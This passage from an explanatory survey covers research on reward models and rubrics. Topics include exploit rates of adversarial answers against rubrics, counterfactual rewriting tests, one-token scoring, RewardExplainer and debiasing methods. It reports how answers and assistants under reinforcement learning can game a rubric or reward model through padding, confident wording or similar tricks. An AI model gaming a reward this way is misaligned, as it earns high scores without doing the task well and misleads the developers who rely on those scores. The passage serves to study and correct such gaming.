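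Rewriting cut the exploit rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed (0.531 to 0.519). When the researchers let agreement fall to 0.488, the exploit rate dropped to 29.9%. Accuracy stayed at about 65% in both cases. The two headline improvements, in prediction and exploit rate, belong to different rubrics. The selected rubric predicts choices better but has an exploit rate of 43.2%. Combining selection and rewriting gives an exploit rate of about 38%.

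These rates depend on the model that decides whether an answer is an exploit. Roy and colleagues compared its verdicts with the majority view of three people on 42 high-scoring answers. The model flagged 22 as exploits. The people agreed on 16 of those and identified three that the model had missed. The true rates are probably somewhat lower than reported, though 42 answers is a small sample. A stronger attacker could raise the rates. The rewritten criteria were also tested against the same kind of attack that produced the examples used to rewrite them, so they may do less well against a different kind.

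Even so, more than a third of attempts succeeded after the repair. Such cases may never come up when a developer uses a rubric to rank ordinary answers, but they matter much more if the developer trains an assistant to score well on it.

### Training on a rubric's choices

Xie and colleagues tested a mild form of such training. Their judge used the rubric from HelpSteer3 to label pairs of answers to real user prompts, and they then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly on those pairs. The table gives the model's win rates on two benchmarks, before and after a statistical correction for style or length.

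| Training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-corrected | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 42.8% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Labels from a Skywork reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% | 44.8% | 41.5% |
| Labels from Auto-Rubric's judge | 54.2% | 57.0% | 42.8% | 42.2% |

The reward model's labels gave slightly better raw scores, but the rubric's labels gave better corrected scores. This is consistent with the rubric rewarding length and formatting less, which is plausible because its criteria include concise wording and avoiding excessive formatting. However, the first two rows come from another team's paper, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. Without a run that uses Qwen3's labels with no rubric, we also can't tell whether the better corrected scores come from the rubric or from Qwen3 itself.

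The experiment is a weak test of gaming, because the judge labelled a fixed set of answers once and the assistant could not try new ones against it. Go and colleagues' overoptimisation test had the same limit. In reinforcement learning, the assistant would keep trying new answers, and any trick that earned a high score would become more common even if the assistant never saw the rubric. Neither Roy and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues trained a model this way, and both call it an open question for their rubrics.

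## Testing explanations of reward models by rewriting responses, 2024–2026

Researchers usually judge a rubric or constitution by how well it predicts choices. But a principle can predict a reward model's scores without naming anything that affects them, just as the rule about racial groups matched the invented model that only counted arrests. For example, if answers that cite a source score higher but also contain fewer spelling mistakes, the model may be penalising the mistakes and giving no credit for the sources.

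A developer can test whether citing a source affects a reward model's score by deleting the source from an answer, changing nothing else, and scoring the answer again. This counterfactual test compares an answer with a version that differs in one chosen respect. It suits reward models well because they can score thousands of edited answers cheaply, while every new human judgement costs money. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features of prose this way. Others have tested longer lists of attributes, and also principles written in free text.

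### Edits that reverse a choice

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains one comparison at a time. The method starts with a prompt and two answers that the reward model has scored. For each of 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, neutrality and verbosity, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in each answer and rewrites the text around them. It makes the higher-scored answer worse on that attribute and the lower-scored answer better, which gives 30 edited answers per comparison.

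The reward model then compares each edited answer with the other original answer. Jiang and colleagues call an edit that flips the model's choice a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual. In one of their examples, a user asks for advice about a school exam. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its score but leaves it ahead, while rewriting it to encourage cheating puts it behind.

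Over many comparisons, the share of edits that flip the choice shows how sensitive the model is to each attribute. Jiang and colleagues compared three small open reward models, only one of which had trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. On prompts from that part, edits that worsened this model's preferred answers flipped its choices most often when they concerned harmlessness, refusing to answer, sensitivity or neutrality. The order of attributes was quite different for an older model with the same architecture. This difference supports the method because the researchers could predict it from the training data.

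Two models can also make the same choice for different reasons, which a fidelity score on unedited pairs can't be used to detect. In one pair, both the older and the newer model preferred an answer that declined to give private information about a phone number. The older model's choice flipped when edits made this answer less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive. Of the five edits that most lowered the newer model's score for the answer, only those for sensitivity and informativeness flipped its choice. Other edits revealed faults, such as when a user asked about betting on dog fights. The newer model preferred an answer that avoided the question, but scored that answer higher after GPT-4o made it disrespectful.

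Flip rates depend on the gap between the two original scores as well as on the attribute. An edit that lowers the preferred answer's score by one point reverses a choice between answers half a point apart, but not between answers three points apart. A reward model that gives close scores will therefore look more sensitive to every attribute. Flips were also harder to find for long answers. The method could flip the choice by editing either answer in 69% and 80% of comparisons on the two parts of HH-RLHF, where answers are a few sentences long, but in only 33% on HelpSteer2, where they are about 800 words long.

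### Rewriting twice

A language model asked to change one property of a response usually changes others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o corrects spelling mistakes even when told to change nothing else. If the original responses contain mistakes, comparing them with the rewrites measures the effect of the corrections as well as that of the intended change.

The solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, reversing the first change, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Both have passed through GPT-4o, so both should have the same side effects. The original's score is A₁ + S, where A₁ is the contribution of the property under test and S is the contribution of everything GPT-4o tends to alter. The first rewrite removes the property and scores A₀ + S′. The second restores it and scores A₁ + S″. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives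 A₁ − A₀ + (S − S′), which includes the side effects. Comparing the two rewrites gives A₁ − A₀ + (S″ − S′), and the last term is zero on average if the side effects are the same in both directions.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The property was whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the score. They deliberately put typos into the reviews that start with a vowel, then scored everything with FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3. Two of their reviews received these scores:

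| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, 30% of words misspelled | −7.6 (vowel) | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 (consonant) | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

From these two reviews alone, the three ways of estimating the effect of a vowel are as follows.

| Method | First review | Second review | Estimated effect |
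|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the originals with each other | | | −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4 |
| Compare each original with its first rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −1.0 |
| Compare the two rewrites | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 | −0.05 |

The first two methods suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that begin with a vowel, and the third estimates an effect of almost exactly zero. Across the whole dataset, the first two estimates became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the third stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

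The cancellation assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o lengthens answers when it makes them more helpful and shortens them when it makes them less helpful, the estimate for helpfulness includes the effect of length, though length is then arguably part of what the instruction meant by "helpful". The cancellation also assumes that the property and the side effects add up without influencing each other. If a formal tone helps a clean answer but looks absurd in one full of typos, the method measures only the effect on clean text, because the rewrites contain no typos.

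Reber and colleagues then compared their estimates with simple averages over unedited answers for several leading reward models. The averages gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects of sentiment. The researchers conclude that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mostly an artefact of comparing unedited answers. An NCSOFT model designed to correct biases in FsfairX, such as length, had also improved less than the averages implied. Findeis and colleagues' tables of suspected biases in human datasets also rely on unedited answers, so they have the same weakness.

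### Scoring every one-word answer

Rewriting can only test a property that someone has already named. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead scored every possible one-token answer to a prompt, mainly "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Tokens are the units of text that language models read and write, including words, word fragments, emojis, pieces of code and blank spaces. The researchers ranked the tokens by score for ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They tried about 128,000 tokens on models based on Llama 3 and about 256,000 on those based on Gemma.

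The top words for the smallest Gemma model are unsurprising, with "LOVE" at 4.56, followed by "felicity", and "wonder" and "hope" not far behind. The bottom consists mostly of slurs and words for violence, with scores around −9.5, but it also includes "pathologist" and "blacks", which scores −9.25, close to "killers" at −9.31.

Christian and colleagues found that the reward models gave low scores to references to certain groups, including "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". They suggest that this may be an unintended result of training for harmlessness. Plausibly, these words often appear in the hateful answers that annotators reject, so the reward model learns to penalise the words as well as the hatred.

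A list of principles would probably miss this. A language model that reads such a preference pair would explain the choice with "avoid hateful language", which correctly describes the annotators' reason. The reward model learned something closer to "prefer the answer that doesn't mention a minority", but possibly no annotator followed that principle, and a language model is unlikely to propose it.

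The search also found that frequent tokens score higher than rare ones, and that models trained for similar purposes rank the tokens very differently, even when they come from the same developer. The models' scores distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, but a negatively worded prompt reversed this.

An exhaustive search is limited to one-token answers because Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 16 billion answers of two tokens. A search that replaces tokens step by step found similar biases in longer strings, but it doesn't cover all the possibilities. A low score for a single word also doesn't show how the model would score a good paragraph containing it.

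Some of these patterns come from the language models that reward models start from, not from the preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced value biases to this source by combining the same token search with reward models trained under controlled conditions. Even a perfect description of the preference pairs would leave out such biases.

### RewardExplainer

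He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, published in September 2026, trained a language model to write principles for a particular reward model, using edited answers to check them. They call the principles mechanisms. Each describes one behaviour that an editor could add or remove, such as "restates the original equation before solving it". The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads 4,825 pairs of answers, knowing which one the reward model scored higher, and writes a few principles for each. The prompt invites it to include shortcuts such as unnecessary length. A smaller model, the explainer, learns to write similar lists.
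2. The explainer writes four varied lists for each of 4,000 pairs, and a program removes duplicates.
3. Another language model marks the phrases in both answers that show the behaviour. It drops the principle unless the behaviour is clear in the higher-scored answer and absent or weaker in the other.
4. The same model edits around the marked phrases, adding the behaviour to the lower-scored answer and removing it from the higher-scored one. A principle passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.
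5. For each pair of answers, the program collects the principles that passed both tests into one list and an equal number that did not into another. It then trains the explainer to favour the list of successes.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs without a separate reward model. Let π(M) be the probability that the explainer now writes list M, and π₀(M) the probability before this step. If M⁺ is the list of successes and M⁻ the list of failures, the penalty is

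−log sigmoid(β[log(π(M⁺)/π₀(M⁺)) − log(π(M⁻)/π₀(M⁻))])

This penalty has the same form as the one for training a reward model on pairs, except that a list's score is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the explainer has become to write it. He and colleagues set β to 0.1. At the start, neither list's probability has changed, so the penalty is 0.69. If the explainer becomes 100 times more likely to write the successful list and 100 times less likely to write the other, the penalty falls to 0.34. After training, the explainer writes principles for a new pair in one pass, with no edits.

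In one published test, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the principle is that the answer addresses the question directly before giving context. The lower-scored answer opens with facts about cattle. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raises its score from 0.30 to 3.03. The higher-scored answer already opens that way, and moving the statement to the end lowers its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

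### Results on three reward models

He and colleagues tested the method on FsfairX, a small Skywork model and RM-Mistral-7B. For each, they trained three explainers, with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. They then tested three principles for each of 300 new pairs. The table shows the share that passed both tests, as a range where the three explainers differ.

| Source of the principles | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
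|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' attributes | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Explainer after step 1 | 32–33% | 25–28% | 36–40% |
| Explainer after step 5 | 44–48% | 38–41% | 43–45% |

Explainers trained to imitate GPT-4o were not clearly better than GPT-4o, and on Skywork the result was worse. The training in step 5 then added 5 to 16 points, so the gain comes from the reward model's responses to the edits. The gain seems fairly stable, since three training runs with different random seeds, for one explainer on RM-Mistral, gave between 43% and 44%, about six points above GPT-4o.

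The first row understates what Jiang and colleagues' method can do, because in this comparison GPT-4o picked three of the 15 attributes for each pair. The original method tests all 15 and reports which ones mattered. The row mainly shows that broad attribute names chosen in advance make poor explanations.

Even with the best explainer, more than half of the principles fail. The standard for passing is also fairly low, because any change in the score counts if it is in the right direction. If every edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of the principles would pass both tests by luck. Some of the 44–48% that pass may therefore do so by luck, and requiring a minimum change in the score would make a pass more informative.

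He and colleagues also had a judge model use one principle at a time to pick the answer that fitted it better. After step 5, the judge's pick matched the reward model's choice 82–92% of the time, compared with 75–79% for GPT-4o's principles. This agreement resembles fidelity but is easier to achieve, because the explainer had seen the pair and knew which answer scored higher. Measuring fidelity would require the judge to apply the principles to other pairs.

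A principle can fail the test because it is wrong or because the edit was poor. Two judge models gave the edits average ratings above 9 out of 10 on a sample of 50 pairs, though one of them had also written the edits. Even a highly rated edit can change more than one thing. In the cattle example, the original answer contained the claim that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly", and the added sentence makes this muddled answer clearly correct. The edit of the other answer also deleted a closing offer of further help. Either change could account for part of the shift in score.

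RewardExplainer does not rewrite twice, but testing both the addition and the removal of a behaviour offers some of the same protection. Suppose every edit also corrects typos, which raises the score by two points. Adding or removing an irrelevant behaviour then raises the score by two, so the principle correctly fails the removal test. But a behaviour that really is worth one point also fails, because removing it changes the score by −1 + 2 = +1. Comparing two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues do, would recover the one-point effect.

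### Six biases and the effect of retraining

To look for faults in RM-Mistral, He and colleagues generated principles for 50 pairs. They kept those that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model's choice differed from the human one. GPT-5.5 condensed these into six possible biases. The researchers illustrated each with a small change to the same answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy":

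| Bias towards | Example of the change |
|---|---|
| Padding | repeats the same point in a second sentence |
| Polished style | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Mirroring | first restates the user's earlier figure of 68% |
| Broader scope | adds a remark about precision and recall |
| Decisiveness | replaces "can" with "should" |
| Quantified uncertainty | adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

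They found biases for the other two reward models in the same way and tried to train them out. They used GPT-4o to add one of the biases to the rejected answer in existing preference pairs. A second check kept only pairs where the chosen answer was still better and free of the bias. This left 528 to 811 pairs per reward model, which they mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs for retraining. As a control, they retrained each reward model on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench both test whether superficial features mislead a reward model.

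| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs | Half biased pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

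Ordinary pairs alone accounted for more than half of the gain on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench, the targeted pairs accounted for most of the improvement in FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork, initially the strongest of the three, barely changed. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, changed by less than two points for each model.

The gains for FsfairX and RM-Mistral are some evidence that the principles describe real weaknesses. A stronger control would have used six biases that a person listed from memory. Padding and confident wording are well-known biases, so such a list might have worked just as well.

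### Searching for biases automatically

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) also uses language models to propose biases and check them over several rounds, according to He and colleagues. It stops at identifying the biases.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) has a language model write each suspected shortcut as a line of code, such as a check for the word "never". Running the check on a whole dataset always gives the same result, which a judge model does not guarantee. The method keeps checks that are associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then tests whether a trained model relies on the pattern by having a language model edit the pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning, and measuring whether the trained model's probability for the associated label falls.

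The results show that models do not always rely on patterns in their training data. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction. The program found ten patterns in this data. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, although both models learned from the same examples. In a sentiment classification test, the program found patterns in the data but no model that relied on them.

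For reward models, they ran only the search and the statistical check, using the pairs in RewardBench 2. The resulting patterns describe that dataset, and it remains untested whether any reward model uses them. Code also works better for surface patterns than for qualities such as tact.

### Biases in strong reward models

Several teams have tried to remove known biases, with mixed success. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2. To measure length bias, they generated three answers to each question in a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a correct one padded to about 477 words. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

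All five models failed this test. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded, and could prefer a concise wrong answer to it. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. "Prefer the longer answer" once described many reward models fairly well, but "prefer the shorter answer" now fits some of their successors better.

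All five models also scored a plainly stated wrong answer above the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front. Hedging a correct answer this way lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. But RewardExplainer found that RM-Mistral favours answers that point out uncertainty or append a confidence percentage. The models differ, so both findings may be right, but it is also possible that precise-looking caveats raise an answer's score while plain admissions of doubt lower it, a distinction the principle "prefer confident answers" would miss.

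Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases from inside the models. For length, they averaged the model's internal states for padded answers and for concise ones, and scaled the difference to a unit vector p. They replaced each internal state h with h − (p · h)p, which removes the part of h that lies along p. This reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and the order of answers without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. The bias towards agreeing with the user and the bias for or against the writing style of particular language models were harder to remove. The researchers suspect that such properties are entangled with real quality and with each other, so removing a single direction may redirect a bias instead of ending it.

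In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) found the neurons whose activity rises or falls most consistently with one of five style features, such as length or bold text, and fixed their activity at its median. This barely changed the accuracy of the reward model FsfairX on RewardBench, which went from 95.1% to 95.3% on pairs where the better answer is longer and from 77.9% to 78.0% on pairs where it is shorter. Subtracting a simple length penalty from the score narrowed the gap more, lowering accuracy to 93.5% on the first kind of pair and raising it to 85.1% on the second. Length apparently affects the score through more than the neurons that track it, and those neurons may not be the main route. Still, assistants trained on the adjusted scores did somewhat better in most tests.

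### Properties that interact and properties nobody proposes

Fixing all five sets of neurons at once also slightly lowered FsfairX's accuracy on pairs where the better answer has fewer paragraphs, from 75.6% to 74.9%, although the intervention was meant to raise it. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the separate interventions affect one another.

Tests that edit one property at a time can also misjudge how much each property matters. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point to answers that look careful, and either citing a source or stating a limitation is enough to earn it. An answer that does both keeps the point when an editor removes only one, so the test detects neither property's effect. If the model instead requires both, removing either one loses the full point, and adding the two effects suggests that the properties are worth two points together rather than one.

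Principles that hold for single pairs may also fail to combine into a rule for the whole model. He and colleagues grouped RM-Mistral's principles from 100 pairs into 15 general ones. One favours answers that keep to the task with little extra commentary, and another favours answers that go beyond the question to add background and wider implications. Each may be right for some prompts, but the list doesn't specify which. He and colleagues report no test of how well the 15 principles together predict the model's choices on new pairs. Averaging over many answers, as Reber and colleagues do, can instead hide effects that differ between prompts, because a property that gains a point on half of the prompts and loses one on the other half has an average effect of zero.

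An explainer that compares two answers can only identify differences between them. In one published example, the task is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where v is −1. One answer works through the steps and arrives at 24, and the other just gives 4. RM-Mistral gave the first 4.8 points and the second 2.4. All three principles that RewardExplainer produced concern the worked steps, and all three passed both tests. Removing the steps lowered the score by 3.6 points, more than the 2.4-point gap between the answers. None of the principles mentions that both answers are wrong, because that can't explain the difference in score. Explanations of such pairs would not show how little the reward model penalises wrong answers.
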